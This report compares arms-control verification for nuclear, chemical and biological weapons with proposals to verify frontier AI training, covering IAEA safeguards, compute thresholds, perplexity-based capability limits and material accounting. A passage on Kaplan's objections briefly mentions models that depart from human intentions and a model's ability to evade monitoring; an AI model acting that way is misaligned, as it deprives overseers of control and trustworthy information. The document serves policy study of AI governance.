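# How verifiable is frontier AI development? A comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

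## What verification is, and how the three weapons regimes and AI development work

Verification, in arms control, means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreed rule. Over about seventy years, states have built several systems for doing this, in which inspectors weigh uranium, cameras record reactor halls day and night, and satellite images are used to count missile silos. No such international system exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit how companies and governments develop it, but all of these proposals face the practical difficulty that signatory governments would want to know what their rivals were doing with their computers.

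Verification is meant to deter and reassure states as well as to catch cheats. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that weak verification gives states less to fear from breaking a rule, more reason to break it before others do, and a better chance of getting away with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the world's civilian nuclear material, describes its task as deterrence "through the risk of early detection" in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), an essay by two nuclear specialists for people working on AI, adds that governments plan for the worst when they don't know what a rival is doing. American planners, for example, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike.

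### Correct declarations and complete ones

Most verification begins with a declaration, a party's own report of what it holds and does. A declaration is incorrect if something in it is false, as when a plant reports 100 kilograms of plutonium but holds 92. It is incomplete if it omits something that belongs in it, such as a country's second plant. Inspectors can check correctness at a declared plant with scales, seals and the plant's books. They can't establish completeness by visiting declared plants, because an undeclared one could be anywhere in the country.

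The IAEA's yearly conclusions distinguish between confirming that declared nuclear material is in peaceful use and confirming that no undeclared material exists. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Another 31 states received the same narrower finding. They had not brought into force an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and locations. The figures for the following year were similar, with 75 states receiving the full conclusion and 63 still under evaluation, according to an EU statement to the agency's board in June 2026. The IAEA, the largest inspectorate of its kind, therefore gives full assurance for about two in five of the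 states where it works. Most of the other states lack the full conclusion because they have no protocol in force or their evaluation is unfinished, so the gap does not imply general suspicion of them.

Checks on the correctness of a declaration can fail when inspectors lack access. According to the same EU statement, Iran's lack of cooperation left the agency unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared. The agency drew no conclusion for 2025 for several Iranian facilities.

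### Finding a breach and acting on it

Verification ends with a finding, and enforcement is what states then do about it. A different body usually decides on enforcement. The IAEA, for example, cannot itself punish a state. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council. The council can then impose sanctions or resort to force.

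An arms control agreement can collapse even when verification works. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and then restored sanctions. Iran complied at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, and reduced its compliance only as the sanctions tightened. Commitments can also outlast inspections. New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, yet both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits. Neither had inspectors on the ground to confirm this during the treaty's last three years. A limit on AI development could likewise collapse despite being easy to verify, or hold for a while when nobody can verify it.

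### The three weapons regimes

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, commits its members not to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. By Baker's count, the NPT and its regional companion treaties hold all but ten countries to that commitment: those five and another five that have joined none of the treaties. The IAEA checks compliance through a system called safeguards. Each state declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material. Inspectors measure the stocks and compare them with the records (material accountancy), check that plants match their declared layout, and install cameras and seals. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026),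 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, operated nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. Its field work in 2024 covered over 1,300 sites. In the five nuclear-weapon states, however, safeguards cover only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, and do not limit the states' arsenals.

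The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbids all of its 193 members to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch the destruction of stocks. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants, because some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas have uses in pesticides and inks too. The convention lists the chemicals of concern, and plants that handle them above set amounts must declare themselves. Besides routine visits, the OPCW can send fact-finding missions after an alleged violation, and a member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site in another member's territory. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the small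 inspectorate at about 100 international civil servants and notes that a seven-year limit on service causes it to lose experienced staff. The OPCW (2025) describes its 2024–2025 budget as a correction after more than a decade in which inflation reduced its purchasing power.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older than the CWC and has much weaker provisions for verification. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and bars its members from developing, producing, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological and toxin weapons. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* lists 190 member states. No organisation implements the convention. A support unit in Geneva, which the members enlarged from three staff to four in 2022, organises meetings and collects annual reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The BWC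 Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025) puts the record number of states reporting in a year at 113, so even in that year about 75 members did not report. Nobody inspects the reports' contents. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate. Talks on a verification protocol stopped in 2001, and a working group that has taken up the subject again is due to hold its last scheduled session on 7–11 December 2026.

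Views differ on how much the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of an inspectorate matters. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) argues that a treaty is worth no more than the checks behind it. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme supports this view. Defectors exposed it, according to Wasil and colleagues, and nothing in the convention had detected it. Richard Guthrie, who follows the Geneva meetings, still sees an underlying success in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Biological weapons have not spread as many feared they would, and he credits the convention with a major part in that. Both views can be right if the ban works best on states that had little wish for such weapons to begin with. In that case, the convention's success would offer little reassurance about AI, which every major power wants.

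### Checks inside a state and checks between states

Nuclear weapons are subject to more than one kind of verification, and writers on AI tend to conflate these kinds. Panda and McKeon distinguish nonproliferation safeguards, which they describe as verification *within* a state, from arms control, which is verification *between* states.

Safeguards are used to check whether a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Their core purpose is to detect, in good time, the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. A state breaks the rules by refusing safeguards or by violating them. A standing agency carries out the checks, using much the same methods in each country.

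Arms control has no general form of verification. Rivals negotiate a protocol, and each then judges whether the other's observed behaviour fits it. The aim may be simple transparency, a limit on the number of weapons, or a ban on testing, and the methods vary as widely. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By contrast, a worldwide network of sensors monitors the nuclear test ban entirely from a distance, by detecting signs of an explosion.

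Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, against about 5% for bilateral ones. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors from a rival state. All ten clauses that protect national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, came from bilateral treaties. The sample is small, and its best-known bilateral treaties are between Washington and Moscow, so the figures show only a tendency. Still, they suggest that who inspects, and with what tools, depends largely on which states are parties to the treaty.

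AI proposals borrow from both traditions. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on AI agreements, uses missile factory inspections as its model, including x-raying containers big enough to hold a banned missile. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a scheme to track how much compute (the work done by AI chips, or the capacity to do it) each country devotes to military AI, much as nuclear material is tracked. But nuclear safeguards track civilian material to keep it out of weapons. The scheme would require something closer to accounting for a nuclear-armed state's arsenal, which no agency does.

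Safeguards and arms control are mixed together partly because an AI treaty might need both. Baker points out that such a treaty would plausibly have to restrict companies and governments at once, and take stock of dual-use goods (those with both peaceful and prohibited uses) across entire countries, against well-resourced adversaries. Safeguards are good at stocktaking, while arms control routinely deals with well-resourced adversaries. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, two of the five states whose nuclear facilities the IAEA can inspect only by invitation. Safeguards for AI would have to be comprehensive in those two countries, but nuclear safeguards have been comprehensive only in countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues accept that no existing model fits, and propose a new body with the OPCW's ties to industry and a monitoring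 network like the one for the nuclear test ban.

Both traditions are struggling. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Panda and McKeon think political obstacles have always limited robust nuclear verification more than technical ones have, and they expect the same for AI. If they are right, verifying AI development will require technical methods that work, but those methods will be far from enough.

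### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Making one starts with specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per second. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections between them.

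The training run comes next. The chips feed the network enormous amounts of text and other data, have it predict what follows, measure the error and nudge the weights to reduce it, over and over for weeks or months. The size of the run is the total number of operations:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{share of capacity in use} \times \text{seconds}$$

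A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100s working at 40% of capacity, but about eight years on 1,000. Developers who want to finish quickly will therefore find it hard to avoid using a large cluster, and large clusters are visible partly because of their power use. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples or by trial and error so that it follows instructions, writes code or acts as an agent. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original run, although at the largest developers it now takes a substantial amount. Running the finished model to answer questions or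 carry out tasks is called inference. It uses the same kinds of chips, and the number needed depends on how many people and programs are using the model.

All of these stages use algorithms. An algorithmic advance is a method that reaches the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Researchers find such methods by thinking and running experiments, and can describe them in a few pages.

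The physical traces fade as one moves from equipment to ideas.

| Part of AI development | Physical trace |
|---|---|
| Chips | Manufactured objects, with factory, sales and shipping records |
| Data center | A building with a large power supply, cooling equipment and waste heat |
| Training run | Weeks or months of heavy power use, in a building that may look the same when it does other work |
| Fine-tuning | A shorter load on the same chips, often too small to notice from outside |
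| Inference | Power use that follows demand, spread over many buildings |
| Model weights | A file, and whatever logs record its copying |
| Algorithmic advance | Almost none, apart from notes, code and the experiments behind it |

Optimism about verifying AI tends to concern the top of this table. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. He limits this conclusion to training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on built-in verification mechanisms that engineers had not yet developed when he wrote. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, make the broader claim that developers' work can be verifiably constrained through deployment as well as development. Deployment means running inference, which has weaker outward signs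 than training.

Chips resemble plutonium in that both are hard to make and possible to count. A data center is more like a chemical plant, a lawful business whose equipment could be used for a forbidden purpose. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI is harder to verify than chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemist can test whether a substance is present. The contrast is weaker for much of what the OPCW inspects, which is also dual-use. Weights and algorithms are closer to biology, where what matters is small, easy to copy and partly in people's heads. Which parts of AI development can inspectors count like nuclear material, which can they only visit like a chemical plant, and for which would states have only one another's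 reports, as under the BWC?

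## Choosing what to control and where to set the threshold

IAEA inspectors at civilian nuclear plants measure uranium and plutonium rather than search for bombs, because a state cannot build a bomb without one of those materials. Every verified limit depends on a similar choice of controlled item, the thing that a rule counts or limits, and a poor choice can make a good treaty impossible to verify. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares two ways to stop a state from building a nuclear bomb. To verify a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in the bomb's core, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly. To verify a ban on turning that material into weapons, they would have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. The second ban needs far more intrusive inspections for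 the same chance of catching a cheat.

### What makes an item checkable

Five properties make an item easier to control. It should be necessary, so that nobody can reach the forbidden result without it, and scarce, so that inspectors have few suppliers and sites to watch. It should be physical, because objects take up space and moving them leaves records. Different inspectors should get the same number when they measure it. Finally, inspectors should be able to distinguish it from permitted activity, because otherwise finding it will prove little.

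| Item | Necessary? | Scarce? | Physical? | Measurable? | Distinguishable from permitted activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, for every nuclear bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes, by weight and composition | Partly: the same plants can make reactor fuel |
| Listed chemicals | For the known agents | Some are; others are common industrial goods | Yes | Yes, by chemical analysis | Partly: it depends on the chemical, amount and purpose |
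| Pathogens | Yes, except for toxin weapons | No: they multiply | Yes, but microscopic | Poorly: a stock can regrow in days | Rarely: vaccine and defence research use them too |
| AI chips | Yes, for frontier training | Yes, at the factory | Yes | Yes, by number and speed | The chip is; its use is not |
| Electricity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by meter | No |
| Algorithms | Yes | No: copies cost nothing | No | No | No |
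| Model capability | It is the concern itself | No: a finished model can be copied | No | Partly, by testing | Poorly: the same skill can serve attack or defence |

Electricity does well in every column but the last. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but so do many other customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals, along with 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Inspectors can use power bills to decide which sites to visit, but not to establish what a site uses the power for.

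A limit needs more than verifiability to be feasible. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), an American think tank's study of past arms control attempts, adds that states need a clear line, the practical ability to stay behind it, and preferably few parties whose consent matters. It also ranks a weapon's military value as the most important factor in whether states want a limit at all. Governments might therefore refuse to count chips even if chips passed every test in the table.

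### Why inspections can reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power without one. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, and their theory explains why states so often refuse to do so.

In their model, state A watches state B, which may try to arm. Each attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A notices it with probability τ, which stands for the level of monitoring. A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and of responding to it. A can offer B up to the whole of that saving, *S*, as a reward for restraint, and will withdraw the reward if cheating comes to light. If *G* is what B would gain from a successful attempt, compared with being punished, B can be trusted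 to comply when

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda G$$

where δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because the new weapon becomes known or because A notices the attempt. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

In an invented example, *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and δ is treated as 1. A must then be able to notice at least a third of failed attempts if one attempt in ten succeeds, and at least seven-eighths if one in five does. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it rises with the speed at which a state can arm. They add that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden warhead matters less under the higher limit.

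There is also a maximum τ, because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. As τ rises, A's prospects in a war or an arms race improve, until A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. B will not accept a τ beyond that point, which sets the security requirement. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

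Iraq in the 1990s had no such room. The office that had hidden its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed the inspectors, and Washington took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, though they no longer existed. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because it feared exposing how depleted its stocks were, but it accepted limits on battleships, which foreign spies could count in the shipyards without an inspection.

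The trade-off can also ease. American negotiators first wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the INF Treaty, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled for inspections at a single missile plant, Votkinsk, where a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, and the arms races in them account for almost 40% of military spending over two centuries. The cases are good evidence that the mechanism is real and recurrent, but not of how many other negotiations failed because of it.

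AI data centers could fall on either side. Private companies own most of them, which should lower the risk, because civilian sites usually hold fewer military secrets. But the same cluster may run a chatbot and also serve an intelligence agency and a weapons laboratory. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to a US–Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs. To check a run's size, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and records of use. From these they could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national-security work.

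### How civilian use changes the problem

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this trade-off severe. Nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the paper replaces that label with two scales.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 armament technologies by distinguishability and integration, and some moved along these scales over time. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can separate military from civilian activity. It depends on a technology's physical features, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how fast it can be converted from one use to the other. States need more monitoring when the two uses are hard to tell apart. Integration is how widely armies and economies use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more information unrelated to the treaty each inspection exposes.

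| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits possible with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Limits possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States accepted inspectors anyway, since a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider security objection. Chemical weapons have few military uses, but chemistry is used throughout industry, so companies pressed for inspections that would protect their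 trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it has no inspectors.

How easily a technology can be monitored may change over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because their space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets still stood on open pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement that followed, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the visible difference between the rockets. If better satellites were the reason, better sensors could be enough to monitor military AI. If the visible difference was the reason, governments might first have to separate military computing from civilian computing.

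Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" and expect attempts to limit its military uses to fail, because signs of a system's purpose would lie deep in code that states would not show one another. They suggest regulating how states behave with AI instead, and accept that this means responding after the damage is done.

Their argument applies most directly to rules that permit civilian AI and forbid military AI. A limit on the size of training runs doesn't require that distinction, because a run above the limit breaks the rule whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s. The powers couldn't tell civilian vehicle production from preparations for mechanised war, but they could have banned all motor vehicles. That ban would have been much easier to check, but it would have ruined their economies. A compute threshold is a milder version of the same compromise,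 because it forbids some harmless work to make compliance easier to check. It doesn't solve the problem of integration, since inspectors would still have to enter buildings full of other people's secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also left components such as microprocessors out of their cases, so the historical record doesn't settle whether chips themselves can be controlled.

### What past treaties provided for

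Wan and colleagues tested whether states have written the strongest checks for the most dangerous weapons, using 31 agreements in the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala. They scored each from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access.

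Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, close to the Antarctic Treaty's 17.35. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics, since the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other.

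The scores measure what negotiators wrote into the treaties, not how well the checks worked or what checks were possible, so the BWC's score of 18.82 can't show that checks are impossible in biology. Different weights would also change the ranking.

### Why most proposals count compute

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and chips. Only the chips do reasonably well on all five tests, and their supply is unusually concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Knowing the number of chips also puts an upper limit on compute, since each chip can perform only so many operations in a month.

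Setting the threshold by compute also exempts most people from monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its verification scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which covers frontier development without intruding on smaller projects. Daley considers large training runs sensible to monitor because they are industrial events that produce evidence before the model is finished. Inspectors who could examine only the completed model might arrive after someone had copied it.

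The weakness of a compute threshold is the uncertain link between compute and danger. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors might prove that a training run stayed under a limit without anyone knowing whether the limit served its purpose. Daley considers training compute a defensible proxy for now but not a permanent one, partly because models can gain abilities without further training by computing for longer when they answer. Any fixed threshold also permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

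### Thresholds from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Four of them, all from 2025, include a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues) is the strictest and would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) set it at 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times the strictest limit.

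These numbers mean more as chips and days. On 10,000 H100s working at 40% of capacity, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> takes 1,000 chips just as long.

| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Time on 10,000 H100s | Proposals with this limit |
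|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1,000 | 3 days | Scher and colleagues |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10,000 | 29 days | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 100,000 | 9½ months | None of the four |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,000,000 | 8 years | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |

A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> covers a few enormous installations, while a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> also covers clusters that many universities and mid-sized companies could house. The lower limit leaves more margin for error about what is dangerous, but it gives inspectors many more buildings to check.

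Three of the four add a lower tier, above which developers need a licence or must accept monitoring. Aguirre starts this tier at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as do Miotti and colleagues. Scher and colleagues start monitoring at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or at 16 H100s, which would take about 18 days to perform that many operations. Only Scher and colleagues set a numerical limit on later training of an existing model, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

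Miotti and colleagues also cap processing speed at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, and Aguirre caps it at 10<sup>20</sup>. At the lower speed, a run would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so the speed cap would usually stop a developer before the cap on the total did. The speed cap is also easier to check, because inspectors can work out a cluster's top speed in a single visit by counting its chips (about 10,000 H100s for the lower cap), whereas to check a total they have to know what the chips did for months.

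None of these numbers marks a natural boundary. Nuclear inspectors at least have the significant quantity, which is based on the amount of material needed for one bomb, but no experiment has found a FLOP total at which a model becomes dangerous. CNAS observes that the most durable bans have had an obvious line, such as "no gas". Negotiators would instead have to agree on a round number and defend it against new findings.

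### Limiting capability instead

A rule could avoid the proxy and limit how capable models become. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

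$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits on perplexity and other measures, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

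Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the mechanism as a series of steps, with safeguards required before each one. Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as a measure because a better training method lowers perplexity even when the FLOP total stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who called perplexity directionally much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

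Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and welcomed shared measures, but gave three objections to basing a limit on this one. The first is that it covers only pretraining, the initial run on text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and error. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. In the same report, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

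That reversal is a bigger problem than the size of any gap. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. This applies to Anthropic's score as well as to perplexity. A limit can still work with unequal units, because it only has to separate models above a line from models below it, but it can't work if the measure puts models in the wrong order. A FLOP total has inaccuracies too, but it can at least include the operations used for reinforcement learning.

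Kaplan's second objection is that developers could very easily make the figure look worse without weakening their models. A limit on plutonium doesn't have this problem, because the owner can't make the plutonium weigh less. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

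Both companies were writing about commitments that developers might make to one another. Any such measure would have to meet a higher standard in a treaty between rival states. Inspectors would need to run the model themselves on text its developer had not seen, which would require access to one of the company's most closely guarded files. They could test only declared models, so they would still have to know where the chips were to establish that no undeclared models existed.

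## Accounting for declared stocks: nuclear material and AI chips

To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors have to know how many AI chips a country has and where they are, much as nuclear inspectors have to know how much plutonium it has. The IAEA has kept accounts of nuclear material for decades, but at plants that process plutonium or uranium in bulk, they almost never balance exactly. Chips should be easier to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers, but manufacturers had sold millions of them before any international register existed.

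### How inspectors keep a nuclear account

A country under safeguards divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, such as a reactor, a store or one section of a reprocessing plant (which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel), where operators can measure whatever crosses the boundary. Operators keep a ledger of every batch that arrives or leaves, and of material that forms inside a reactor or disappears through radioactive decay. About once a year, they measure everything on hand and close the ledger for that period. Inspectors check the ledger against delivery receipts and weighing records, count containers, analyse samples and test the operator's instruments. The agency's staff also match shipment reports from one area with receipt reports from another.

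The IAEA plans this work around the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These amounts allow for material lost in manufacturing. How quickly inspectors should notice a loss depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. The agency's traditional timeliness goals for detecting a sudden loss loosely follow these times.

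| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh fuel or chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

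For metal, the time goal for detecting a loss is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could detect a loss on schedule and still be too late to stop a state from making the parts.

### How large a loss can go unnoticed

When the books close, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

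The amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) that inspectors expect depends on the material's form. Fuel assemblies and sealed drums are items, which inspectors can identify one by one, so their MUF should be zero and any other result needs an explanation. Powders, liquids and gases are bulk material. The IAEA expects their MUF to differ from zero because scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate and some material stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it. Some of that residue comes out only when workers dismantle the plant.

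If a reprocessing plant starts the year with 150 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,910 kg and ends with 190 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 50 kg, or more than six significant quantities. But based on operating experience in the 1970s, the IAEA expects an error at such plants with a standard deviation of about 1% of throughput. For this plant that is 80 kg, so a MUF of 50 kg is within the expected error.

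Inspectors therefore need a rule for when to raise an alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, they should set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. To set it off 95% of the time, a real loss has to be larger than that by another 1.645 standard deviations:

$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 80\ \text{kg} \approx 263\ \text{kg} \approx 33\ \text{significant quantities}$$

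A loss of 132 kg would have a 50% chance of triggering an alarm, while a loss of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

The same arithmetic gives the plant size at which accounting alone stops working. The table applies it to the error the IAEA expects at each kind of plant, and assumes that the uranium plants handle low-enriched uranium.

| Plant | Expected error | Most material per balance at which inspectors can reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity |
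|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg plutonium |

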